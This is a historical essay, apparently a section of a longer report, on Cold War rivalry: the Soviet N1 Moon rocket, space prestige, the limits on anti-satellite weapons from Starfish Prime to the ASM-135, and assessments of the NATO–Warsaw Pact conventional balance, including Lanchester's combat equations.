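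Soviet leaders approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, and they divided the work between rival design bureaus. Korolev had quarrelled over fuels with the leading Soviet engine designer, Valentin Glushko, so he turned to a maker of aircraft engines for his Moon rocket, the N1. Those engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them, compared with five on the American Saturn V. If each engine had a 99% chance of working, all thirty would work only 74% of the time, and all five about 95%. The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, but one that exploded could wreck its neighbours. Engineers had no stand for testing the whole first stage, so they found many of its faults in flight.

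All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad in July 1969, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The Soviet Union stopped the programme in 1974, and until the late 1980s its officials generally denied that they had been racing to the Moon.

### Racing for prestige

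Barnhart argues that the space race was a competition for prestige, and that political scientists have been wrong to treat it as an extension of the arms race. A country has prestige, as she defines it, if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. A secret weapon can't bring prestige, even if it makes a country safer. Countries competing for prestige therefore choose achievements that are rare, dramatic and easy for non-experts to understand. She expects the leading country to be slow to join the competition, since it likes things as they are, and then to overspend once a close rival threatens its reputation.

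The CIA predicted in 1955 that the first satellite would bring incalculable prestige to the country that launched it, but Eisenhower gave priority to missiles. After Sputnik he insisted, correctly, that it posed no additional threat, and he tried to keep the American space programme to useful science. By 1960 the United States had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union, with better instruments, yet 59% of people polled in France expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and 18% expected the United States to. Kennedy complained that nobody believed American claims to be ahead of the Soviets "because they have the booster and the satellite". He said he would have preferred to desalt the ocean if that had been as dramatic as space flight.

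The argument works less well for the immediate reaction to Sputnik. Eisenhower knew that he could learn little about Soviet missiles from the satellite, but Congress and the newspapers didn't have his information, so they found it hard to separate prestige from physical safety. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe a psychological shock to the American public, while the polls Barnhart cites suggest the alarm was mainly among the elite. In the first weeks only half of Americans said they were surprised, and 61% thought satellites would probably serve good purposes. Democrats looking for an issue for the 1960 election had good reason to keep the alarm going.

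In *The American Space Exploration Narrative from the Cold War*, Holland and Burns (2018) coded forty policy documents by theme. They found 21 references to competition with the Soviet Union and 11 to American prestige under Eisenhower, and 10 and 4 under Kennedy. These counts don't settle the argument about prestige, because the example they give of "competition" is a complaint about the Soviet lead in world prestige.

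The Soviet case, which Barnhart leaves to other historians, is harder to explain by prestige. The push for Sputnik came mainly from Korolev and his engineers, and Khrushchev appreciated its propaganda value only after the launch. Secrecy seems odd for a lunar programme meant to win admiration, though a successful landing would have been public at once and secrecy made failure less embarrassing. Prestige seems the best explanation of why the United States went to the Moon, but not of everything both countries did with rockets.

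### Offers to go together

In September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. A year earlier, he had said that beating the Soviets was the only reason to pay for the program. But by then Apollo's costs were rising, Congress was growing restless, and the two countries had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A joint landing would also have prevented a Soviet victory.

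Moscow gave no official answer. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled decades later that his father had turned down an earlier approach because working together would have shown the Americans how few missiles he had. By late 1963, Sergei said, his father was coming round to the idea. This is one man's recollection. Kennedy died that November, and Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without its consent. Cooperation remained modest, and Holland and Burns mention only exchanges of minimal technical data in Kennedy's time.

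In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other's ships over about two days. Engineers from the two countries had to agree on a docking mechanism and provide an airlock between Apollo's low-pressure, nearly pure oxygen and Soyuz's more ordinary air. President Nixon had signed the agreement for the flight in Moscow in May 1972, in the same week as the first treaty limits on missiles, and the mission was more a product of better relations than a cause of them. At the time of the flight, the Soviet Union was deploying its first intercontinental missiles with several independently aimed warheads. American and Soviet crews did not fly together again before the Soviet Union collapsed.

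### A substitute for the arms race?

Saturn V was useless as a weapon, and landing on the Moon threatened nobody's nuclear forces. The Moon race can therefore look like a harmless outlet for the rivalry. Barnhart raises the possibility that prestige races are a relatively peaceful alternative to conflict, but she leaves the question open.

The missile figures are hard to reconcile with the idea, because both countries built up their arsenals in the same decade that they were trying to reach the Moon. After Sputnik, Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes, and admitted that two-thirds of it was more for public opinion than for any real need. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the United States started or accelerated at the same time. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos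 and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union went from four launchers in 1961 to 1,527 by October 1972, plus 516 on submarines, according to a declassified estimate on the website The Black Vault.

Sputnik didn't cause all of the missile build-up. The United States was already paying for several long-range missiles in 1955, and the Soviet Union had more reason to build them after it backed down over Cuba. There is little sign that Apollo replaced military spending, since defence had about ten times Apollo's share of the American budget, though the build-up might have been even larger without Apollo.

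There is a stronger case that reconnaissance satellites restrained the competition. In 1967 Johnson, by then president, told a private audience that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because it had shown that the United States was building things it did not need. McNamara said the same year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

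But photographs showed only what the Soviet Union had already built. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s generally underestimated the Soviet build-up. By the late 1970s the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wanted American forces to guard against any danger of the Soviets being seen as superior, even if that view was "not technically justified". Both governments could by then count each other's missiles quite well, and the numbers themselves had become a matter of prestige.

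## Why did anti-satellite weapons stay limited?

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both using satellites to count each other's missiles. Those satellites followed predictable paths a few hundred kilometres up, and any country with long-range missiles had rockets that could reach them. Each side could therefore have tried to disable the other's satellites.

The United States and the Soviet Union both built anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), which are meant to disable or destroy satellites. As early as October 1959, an American bomber launched a missile that passed 4 or 20 miles from an American satellite, depending on the account. But neither country is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites, and neither deployed many ASATs. For much of the 1960s, the American force consisted of two missiles on a Pacific island.

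### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the central Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt. The electrons gradually damaged the solar cells and transistors of satellites that repeatedly passed through the belt.

*Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman et al., 2010) lists 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time of the test or launched in the following weeks, and attributes damage in at least eight satellites to the test. Transit 4B, an American navigation satellite, lost 22% of its solar power and stopped transmitting after 24 days. Telstar, the first satellite to relay television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion and failed permanently the following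 February. The test also damaged Ariel 1, a joint British-American satellite. Every satellite on the paper's list belonged to the United States or an ally. Soviet satellites may have suffered less damage because their electronics were housed in thick pressurised containers, or Moscow may have kept any failures secret.

Kennedy postponed further high-altitude tests until the astronaut Walter Schirra had flown in October 1962. An Air Force spokesman said afterwards that the radiation would have killed Schirra if he had gone above 640 kilometres. The Soviet Union set off three high-altitude nuclear explosions that autumn, and in 1963 the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in space.

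In *The Politics of Space Security* (2008), the political scientist James Clay Moltz argues that this experience led to much of the later restraint because it taught both governments how easily they could spoil space for their own use. The American military also learned that a nuclear explosion could disable satellites effectively.

### Two missiles on Johnston Island

In September 1962, two months after the Starfish Prime test, General Bernard Schriever of the US Air Force used its results to propose an anti-satellite weapon. His plan, later named Program 437, was to keep nuclear-armed Thor missiles on Johnston Island. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would put hydrogen bombs in orbit and bring them down on American cities with little warning, as Khrushchev had hinted it could. The CIA didn't think any foreign satellite was a serious threat, but Kennedy wanted the weapon as soon as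 possible.

Program 437's large nuclear warhead made up for poor aim. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometres every second, so a missile that arrives one second late misses by about that distance. According to Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), the warhead could probably destroy a satellite within 8 kilometres. In ten test launches between 1964 and 1970, all without a nuclear warhead, nine missiles passed that close to their targets.

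The system would still have been of little use in a war. The Air Force needed 6 to 12 hours to track a satellite and calculate an interception, and an orbital bomb could have landed by then. It had only two missiles ready, at a single site exposed to Pacific storms, and later replaced one warhead with a camera for inspecting satellites. Soviet leaders might also have mistaken a nuclear explosion over the Pacific for the start of a nuclear war, and the explosion would have damaged American satellites again.

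The Vietnam War then drew funding and priority away from Program 437. The Space Review records that the Air Force put the program on standby by 1970, ended it in 1974 and had removed it from the island by 1975. The United States had deployed a nuclear ASAT for a decade despite the damage from Starfish Prime, although that damage gave presidents a strong reason not to use one.

### The Soviet interceptor

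Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled that the Soviet missile designer Vladimir Chelomei came up with the idea of a "satellite fighter" (IS, from its Russian initials) in 1959. RussianSpaceWeb concludes from the available evidence that it was meant to stop American spy satellites, not to respond to American ASATs.

The IS went into orbit and made several manoeuvres to bring its path close to the target's, so it could approach at a much lower relative speed than a missile coming straight up from the ground. Radar guided it in, and it exploded into shrapnel with an effective range of about 50 metres. It therefore needed no nuclear warhead, but the method was slow. To chase a satellite efficiently, an interceptor has to start in nearly the same orbital plane, and the Earth's rotation carries a launch site through that plane only about twice a day, so a target might be out of reach for many hours.

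Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists the tests one by one.

| Years | Interceptors launched | Successful | Failed or probably failed | Result unclear | Catalogued debris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–71 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 545 |
| 1976–78 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 198 |
| 1980–82 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 108 |

(The list dates one pair of these tests to 1973, apparently by mistake, since the serial numbers of the satellites belong to 1976.)

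The weapon seems to get worse with time, but the later tests were partly of new equipment. *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a 1980s article in the American magazine Reason, reported that Soviet engineers were trying out a faster approach to the target and a harder-to-jam infrared sensor, apparently without success. The older radar-guided version was still available.

Altitude was a more serious limit. The IS made its interceptions between 230 and 1,000 kilometres up. Photographic satellites flew in that range, but the main American satellites for missile warning and military communications were about 36,000 kilometres up. The IS could not reach them, so even if it had worked perfectly, it could not have stopped the United States from detecting a missile attack.

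### What the treaties protected

Governments began negotiating limits on weapons in space before the first IS test. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The treaty still allowed Program 437, because its missiles would have flown straight up to their targets without entering orbit, and the IS, because it carried conventional explosives. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, says the superpowers nonetheless understood the treaty to protect satellites used for early warning, crisis communication and verifying arms control.

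In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made part of that understanding explicit. The first SALT agreements limited missiles and missile defences, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, the treaty term for satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) explains in its chapter *ASAT Arms Control* that the promise covered only systems used for verification. It didn't stop either country from building or testing a weapon that could destroy those systems.

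From the 1970s the Soviet Union flew satellites that used radar to look for ships, including American aircraft carriers. The US Navy had more reason to fear these radar satellites than the ones that photographed missile silos, but only the photographic satellites were protected in peacetime. American officials came to want a weapon against the radar satellites.

### Talks between unequal programmes

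The United States had not considered the Soviet tests of 1968 to 1971 serious enough to need a response. By the time testing resumed in 1976, American forces depended more on satellites and officials were more worried. President Gerald Ford ordered a new anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, two days before leaving office. His successor, Jimmy Carter, kept the programme going but proposed talks that March. In 1978 Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, said that the "Russians can kill us in space". The historian Bateman opens *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons* (2020) with this remark.

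The two sides met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna in 1979. They discussed limits on using and possessing ASATs, but the Soviet Union had a weapon that Washington considered operational, while the United States had not yet tested its own. A short test ban would have suited the Americans, who could have continued their work on the ground while the Soviets were unable to test in space, but a permanent ban might have left the United States behind for good. The third round ended in June 1979, when both delegations said they needed to consult at home. The talks never resumed because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the second SALT treaty failed in the US Senate.

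Aaron Bateman's 2022 article on ASATs and arms control in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* describes how conflicting American aims also made a ban difficult. American officials wanted to protect their own reconnaissance satellites and to threaten the Soviet satellites that could help sink American ships. A complete ban would have protected the American satellites but left the United States unable to threaten the Soviet ones.

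In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty at the United Nations to ban weapons stationed in orbit, which would have let it and the United States keep the ASATs they had. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, went much further on 18 August 1983, when he told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put an ASAT into space as long as other countries also refrained, and offered to negotiate the elimination of existing systems. By then the Soviet Union had not tested an ASAT for fourteen months.

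The Soviet Union gave up little by declaring the moratorium, since it had a working weapon and the American one had not yet flown. Specialists disagreed at the time about whether the offer was propaganda or a real attempt to stop a contest that the United States would probably win because of its technology, though it could have been both. The draft treaty that followed had serious problems. It did not define an anti-satellite system, even though the Soviet anti-missile interceptors around Moscow might have been able to hit satellites. It also banned military uses of crewed spacecraft, which would have prevented the American Space Shuttle from launching spy satellites.

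The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on the draft. In a March 1984 report, it told Congress that a ban would be hard to verify and that the United States needed a weapon against Soviet targeting satellites. Bateman's *Weapons in Space* (2024) adds that a ban could have restricted research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, because a weapon able to hit a warhead in space could generally hit a satellite too.

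### An F-15 and a satellite

The new American weapon, the ASM-135, was a two-stage missile that an F-15 fighter released during a steep supersonic climb. A small interceptor then separated, found the target by its heat and steered into it with 63 tiny rocket motors. The interceptor carried no explosive because a collision at several kilometres a second would be enough to destroy a satellite. The aircraft could fly to a point under the satellite's path, so the United States didn't have to wait for the target to pass over a fixed launch site. Day notes in *Sword and shield* that the Soviet radar satellites were a prime target and ran on nuclear reactors, whose heat the infrared seeker could detect.

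Members of Congress objected to testing the American anti-satellite weapon while the Soviet Union was not testing its own. In 1983 the Senate unanimously adopted an amendment by Paul Tsongas that prohibited tests against objects in space unless the president certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban. In 1984 the House wanted a stricter rule that would bar American tests until another country tested. Congress compromised by allowing up to three tests in fiscal year 1985, none before March, and requiring the president to certify that he was seeking the strictest limits consistent with national security.

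Reagan made the certification, and on 13 September 1985 an ASM-135 destroyed Solwind, an American solar-research satellite, at an altitude of 555 kilometres. The collision produced 285 trackable pieces of debris. That December Congress adopted something close to the House's earlier rule and banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test. The Air Force aimed its two remaining test missiles at stars, which let it test the seeker's tracking without hitting an object in space. It had planned for 112 missiles and 20 aircraft, but the manufacturer built only 15 missiles, and the administration cancelled the programme in 1988.

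### Why neither side built more

Most explanations of the restraint start with the usefulness of the satellites. If a country's warning satellites stopped working in a crisis, its leaders might think an attack had begun, so disabling those satellites was dangerous for the attacker too. The missile treaties also depended on photographs from space. The timing of Soviet tests is some evidence for this explanation, since they stopped in December 1971, five months before the SALT agreements, and didn't resume until early 1976, when relations were getting worse. But the tests may instead have stopped because the engineers had finished developing the first version and had nothing more to test.

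Paul Stares, whose *The Militarization of Space* (1985) is a standard history of American policy, thought the shared interest in leaving satellites alone depended on what the satellites did. In the early decades they were used mainly for reconnaissance and early warning. Once they also helped fleets and armies find their targets, each side had more reason to want the other's destroyed. The American anti-satellite programme of 1977 fits his account well, because the satellites it was meant to destroy had nothing to do with warning or arms control.

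The damage from Starfish Prime helps to explain the end of nuclear testing in space and perhaps the move to non-nuclear weapons, but it can't explain restraint in building those weapons. The Soviet Union kept testing its IS anti-satellite weapon even though the tests scattered more than 800 pieces of debris through orbits that Soviet satellites also used.

Poor technology looks like a stronger explanation. A weapon that might take most of a day to reach one satellite, and could not reach the most important ones at all, was not worth buying in quantity. It also gave the other side little reason to respond, as the American reaction to the first Soviet tests shows. But the weapons were poor partly because neither government tried very hard. Both countries were launching satellites to 36,000 kilometres by the mid-1970s, so sending an interceptor there would have been difficult and expensive but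 possible. In 1963 the Air Force put the cost of developing Program 437 at $39 million, about one six-hundredth of what the United States spent on Apollo. The United States also built only 15 ASM-135 missiles, although the ASM-135 was a good weapon for low orbits.

Domestic politics explains that case best, though the foundation's history also mentions technical and budget problems. Congress limited the tests, and it was hard to justify funding a missile that the Air Force could not test against a satellite. The Soviet Union had no legislature that could limit tests, so American politics alone can't account for restraint on both sides. But Andropov's 1983 moratorium gave American opponents of the ASM-135 their best argument, and the congressional ban of 1985 gave the Soviet Union a reason to continue the moratorium, since a single Soviet test would have freed the Americans to resume testing.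 For about three years the two countries in effect had a mutual test ban without a treaty.

The value of satellites for warning and verification was probably the main reason both countries stayed cautious up to the mid-1970s. The weakness of the weapons also contributed. The test ban of the 1980s owed more to Congress and to Soviet fear of American technology.

### How much restraint was there?

A more sceptical reading is that the two countries postponed a contest they both expected. Neither gave up the ability to build ASATs. The Soviet Union kept the IS in service after 1982, and by 1990 it was flight-testing the rocket for a successor, Naryad, designed to launch many interceptors quickly into a wide range of orbits. In May 1985 a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, claimed that his country had also developed an interceptor that went straight up, like Program 437. The United States was testing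 an ASAT and planning missile defences that could also be used as ASATs. The treaties protected satellites in peacetime, but nobody knows how long the two countries would have kept to them in a war.

The sceptics are right that the two governments held back mostly on testing and buying weapons, and much less on research. This restraint still mattered because neither government had a weapon that could quickly destroy the other's warning satellites, so neither had to fear such an attack during the crises of the Cold War.

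The limits on anti-satellite weapons are less certain today. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), 13 countries have or are seeking ways to attack satellites, and the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris by the Secure World Foundation's count. The foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, 2,773 of which are still in orbit.

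Much of the current anti-satellite activity does not destroy satellites. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) describes large-scale jamming by Russia and Iran, and Chinese satellites manoeuvring close to other spacecraft in the high orbits that Cold War weapons never reached. A satellite that can approach another to inspect or repair it can also damage it, so outsiders have trouble telling what it is for. Samson's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that some recent Russian satellites released smaller objects at high speed and were probably testing weapons.

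The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) says Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. Putting the warhead in orbit would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. If Russia detonated it in low orbit, the radiation would damage satellites there, including Russia's own.

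## How strong were the armies facing each other in Europe?

Reconnaissance satellites photographed army bases as well as missile silos. In the 1960s their pictures helped American analysts discover that they had overestimated the size of the Soviet army for years. This mattered because the United States was then trying to make the defence of Western Europe depend less on nuclear weapons.

In May 1962 McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the allies in Athens that NATO needed stronger conventional forces to meet a Soviet attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. Most European governments were reluctant. More soldiers would cost money, and a long non-nuclear war would ruin Germany while leaving American and Soviet territory untouched. They preferred Moscow to expect early nuclear retaliation. The dispute lasted five years. *The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler 1991) argues that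 the 1960s shaped much of European security in the 1970s and 1980s.

France took its forces out of NATO's command in 1966, and in December 1967 the other members adopted the Kennedy administration's doctrine of flexible response. NATO would first try to stop a conventional attack with conventional forces. If that failed, it could escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons. The last resort was a general nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. NATO didn't say when it would move from one step to the next, partly to keep Moscow uncertain and partly because its members still disagreed.

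According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, the allies never fielded the divisions, fighter squadrons or supplies that NATO's strategy of flexible response required, because relying on nuclear weapons was cheaper. By the end of the 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, more than twice as many as in 1960.

### Counting the 175 divisions

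The allies said they did not try harder partly because they thought they could never match the Soviet army. According to Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, McNamara complained to the CIA's director in early 1963 that its estimates were causing people "to despair of the possibility of achieving adequate non-nuclear forces". Estimates in the 1950s had put the Soviet army at 175 active divisions. The 1962 estimate lowered this to about 80 combat-ready divisions and 65 that needed many more men, but it still allowed for 225 divisions after a month's mobilisation.

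McNamara couldn't see how the Soviet Union could afford so many well-equipped divisions when the United States could not afford half as many. Two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described the puzzle in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Soviet army had about twice as many soldiers as the US Army but, if the old estimate of Soviet divisions was right, about eleven times as many divisions. Either the Soviet army was far more efficient than the American one, or many of its divisions were largely unmanned.

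A joint team from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency made a new estimate from scratch. Satellites had by then photographed the whole Soviet Union, so the analysts could check whether most of the divisions on their lists existed. The pictures were too coarse to show how many men each division had. For that, the team relied on secret manuals photographed by Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. The manuals described how the army kept some divisions ready and others as skeletons to fill with reservists. The team concluded that the Soviet Union had between 115 and 135 divisions in early 1963, of which 22 to 45 were skeletons. It found no basis for the 125 extra divisions that analysts in the 1950s had expected the Soviet Union to add within a month.

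Enthoven and Smith also questioned comparing the armies by counting divisions, because a Soviet division was smaller than an American one and had far fewer supply and repair troops behind it. When they compared soldiers and equipment instead, they found that by 1968 NATO had about as many soldiers in central Europe as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance founded in 1955, though the Pact had many more tanks.

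Their method tended to favour NATO in a short war, because supply and repair troops keep an army fighting for months but are less useful if the other side wins in two weeks. Soviet reinforcements could also come by land, while most American ones had to cross the Atlantic. Even so, the recount made a conventional defence look difficult rather than hopeless.

### The Soviet build-up

Khrushchev's successors enlarged the Soviet army from the mid-1960s, gave its divisions more men, tanks and artillery, and left five divisions in Czechoslovakia after invading it in August 1968. In *Soviet Military Power 1985* (1985), a booklet arguing for higher American defence spending, the Pentagon counted 181 Soviet divisions in 1981 and 199 in 1985, with 52,000 tanks. It also reported that Soviet forces had acquired about 15,000 new tanks between 1977 and 1983, while American forces had acquired 5,000.

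The tank figures leave out what America's allies built. The division figures include skeleton divisions, and roughly a quarter of the Soviet army faced China, with which the Soviet Union had fought border clashes in 1969. For the forces in Europe, governments published these counts:

| Count | Soldiers, NATO / Pact | Tanks, NATO / Pact | Artillery, NATO / Pact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Europe, 1973, by NATO governments | 0.78m / 0.93m | 6,000 / 15,500 | — |
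| Atlantic to the Urals, 1988, by NATO | 2.2m / 3.1m | 16,400 / 51,500 | 14,500 / 43,400 |
| Atlantic to the Urals, 1989, by the Pact | 3.7m / 3.6m | 30,700 / 59,500 | 57,100 / 71,600 |

The last two rows are only two months apart. The Pact counted sailors, light tanks and small mortars that NATO had left out, so NATO's three-to-one disadvantage in artillery became near equality in the Pact's figures. But even by its own count, the Pact had almost twice as many tanks as NATO.

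Nuclear parity made these numbers matter more. Suppose Soviet planners thought they had a 70% chance of winning a conventional war in Europe, and that any nuclear war would make victory worthless. If they put the chance of NATO using nuclear weapons at 90%, an attack would have only a 7% chance of success. Strengthening NATO's armies until the 70% fell to 35% would reduce that to 3.5%, which hardly seems worth the money. If parity had cut the chance of nuclear use to 20%, the same improvement would reduce the chance of a successful attack from 56% to 28%.

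The armies didn't become the main deterrent, because even a 20% risk of nuclear war would be terrifying. In an August 1976 briefing, the CIA ranked NATO's ability to escalate first among the reasons the Soviet Union did not attack. NATO's conventional defence came second, because it could deny Soviet forces a quick seizure of territory. *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, a July 1983 article, similarly argued that once anyone used nuclear weapons, the balance would depend mostly on each side's willingness to escalate. The American intelligence agencies had judged in *National Intelligence Estimate 11-14-75* (1975) that Soviet leaders were determined to keep more divisions, tanks and artillery than NATO, but thought both alliances were deterred from starting a war.

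### Could NATO hold?

In the 1980s several American political scientists argued that NATO's chances were better than the official tables implied. John Mearsheimer's *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982) used a US Army measure called the armoured division equivalent, which scores the weapons in a unit and compares the total with an American armoured division's. On this measure the Pact's advantage in central Europe was only about 1.2 to 1. Mearsheimer thought it would stay below 2 to 1 during mobilisation if NATO began mobilising soon after the Pact did.

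He also thought geography helped the defence. Only a few routes across the border between the two Germanies suited large armoured forces, so the Pact couldn't use all its tanks at once. To break through, it would need perhaps three times NATO's strength at the point of attack, and NATO had enough troops along the front to keep it from gaining that advantage while reserves moved up.

Writing in the winter of 1984–85, Barry Posen calculated how many forces each side would need as a battle wore on. He varied the losses, the speed of the Pact's advance, the effect of NATO's aircraft and the value of NATO's larger supply and command organisation. NATO ran out of forces under assumptions close to the pessimistic official view, but held when the assumptions gave it credit for what it spent its money on. The disagreement was therefore more about how well each side would use its tanks than about how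 many it had.

### How much can better weapons make up for?

Military analysts often approached this with equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. Suppose NATO has N tanks and the Pact has P. Each NATO tank destroys n enemy tanks an hour, and each Pact tank destroys p. NATO then loses pP tanks an hour and the Pact loses nN. It follows that the quantity nN² − pP² stays constant throughout the battle, so the two sides are evenly matched when

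nN² = pP².

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If the Warsaw Pact has three times as many tanks as NATO, NATO's tanks must be nine times as effective to compensate. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Lanchester's linear law applies when tanks fight one-to-one duels, or when gunners fire blindly into an area and so hit more when it holds more targets. The two sides are then evenly matched when nN = pP, so weapons three times as effective are enough to offset being outnumbered three to one. The table shows how a battle between 1,000 NATO tanks and 3,000 Pact tanks would end if both sides fought to the finish.

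| Effectiveness of a NATO tank relative to a Pact tank | Square law | Linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Pact wins with 2,828 left | Pact wins with 2,000 left |
| 3 times | Pact wins with 2,449 left | Both sides destroyed |
| 9 times | Both sides destroyed | NATO wins with 667 left |

Estimates of how far better weapons could offset Soviet numbers depend heavily on which of Lanchester's laws of combat is assumed. Under the square law, the Pact would lose only 379 more tanks if NATO tripled the quality of its tanks.

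The square law assumes that every tank can see and shoot at every enemy tank, that gunners switch immediately from destroyed targets to live ones, and that each side's effectiveness stays the same throughout the battle. The simple version also leaves out hills, reinforcements, aircraft and retreats.

Joshua Epstein rejected Lanchester's theory in *The Calculus of Conventional War* (1985), mainly because its equations don't account for a defender giving up ground to reduce losses. He also objected that the square law gives every additional tank its full effect, even though extra tanks on a crowded front may have nothing to shoot at. In his own model, the defender retreats and the attacker slows down when their losses become too high. Epstein measured the result in territory as well as tanks, and he too found that NATO had a good chance of stopping an attack.

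Epstein's model is more realistic, but it requires knowing how many losses each commander would accept, which nobody could observe in peacetime. He also disputed Mearsheimer's three-to-one rule, pointing to battles that attackers had won with smaller advantages. So the optimists agreed on the outcome but not on how to calculate it. In a June 1988 study for the House Armed Services Committee, the Congressional Budget Office warned that any assessment of the balance rested on many highly uncertain assumptions.

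### Fifteen days' warning

The optimists' critics mostly attacked the assumption that NATO would mobilise in time. The historian Eliot Cohen argued in 1988 that Mearsheimer, Posen and Epstein assumed a cooperative alliance and a predictable enemy, and paid too little attention to surprise, deception and Soviet military thought. NATO's sixteen governments might disagree about whether a Soviet exercise was hiding preparations for an attack, as an Egyptian exercise had before the 1973 war. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* recounts that Soviet units practising radio silence around 1981 sometimes moved for days before American intelligence noticed.

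*Mearsheimer's Folly*, a later article in Military Strategy Magazine, supports the critics with British government records. British officials worried that the Pact could prepare a full-scale attack in 15 days or less, that much of the preparation might go unnoticed, and that political caution might delay NATO's response. Roger Facer, a former British defence ministry official, feared a quick attack with a limited objective. Mearsheimer's argument that the Soviets couldn't conquer West Germany quickly doesn't rule out such an attack, because they might have stopped after taking part of the country.

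But in a surprise attack, the Pact would have had to leave most of its army behind and rely on the forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland. These were much closer in size to NATO's than the two sides' fully mobilised armies were to each other. Specialists cited in *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, generally doubted that the Pact would have a substantial manpower advantage in an attack with little preparation, and thought NATO had improved over the previous decade. However, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 3* (1986), NATO's own Military Committee had warned in May 1985 that the alliance's forces might not hold out long enough for governments to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

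The Pact had weaknesses that the tables didn't show. Bird and Bird describe how the CIA learned of gaps in the Pact's training, readiness and supplies from Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who spied for it in the 1970s. The Polish, Czechoslovak and other non-Soviet armies varied in quality, and Moscow could not be sure they would fight willingly.

### Waves of tanks and NATO's nuclear weapons

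The Soviet Union planned to win quickly by attacking in successive waves, or echelons. The first echelon would try to open gaps in NATO's defences and the second would advance through them. A declassified CIA summary of June 1968 describes the same idea on a larger scale. Soviet, Polish and Czechoslovak forces already near the border would attack first, and armies from the western Soviet Union would then take over the offensive. War on the Rocks estimates that a NATO battalion at the front, typically fewer than a thousand soldiers, might have faced 120 tanks within half an hour.

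Attacking in waves would have been useful in a nuclear war because it kept many troops away from the front, where they would have made a good target. A 1964 Czechoslovak plan, found in the Prague archives after the Cold War, assumed that both sides would use nuclear weapons heavily from the start, but still called for Czechoslovak troops to reach Lyon in about nine days.

By the 1970s Soviet officers were looking for ways to fight without nuclear weapons, or at least to delay their use. Glantz describes plans to advance quickly along several routes until the two armies were so mixed up that NATO could not fire a nuclear weapon without killing its own soldiers. The Soviets created operational manoeuvre groups, large armoured units that would slip through gaps early in the battle and raid deep behind the front. Soviet air forces would meanwhile try to win control of the air with non-nuclear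 attacks. NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles were natural targets for the bombers and the raiding units. These changes were part of wider reforms under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977.

Soviet officers did not all expect the plan to work. Bird and Bird found some desperation in the air force's writings about its opening attack, while army officers were confident that NATO's aircraft wouldn't decide the war. Soviet leaders could also plan an offensive without wanting a war. In their 1983 article *Military Power in Soviet Strategy Against NATO*, the Pentagon analysts Petersen and Hines thought these leaders sincerely wanted peace and security in Europe. Soviet planners also kept preparing for the plan to fail. A map from a 1979 exercise, which Poland released in 2005, shows nuclear strikes across West Germany, the Low Countries and Denmark in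 response to NATO strikes on Poland.

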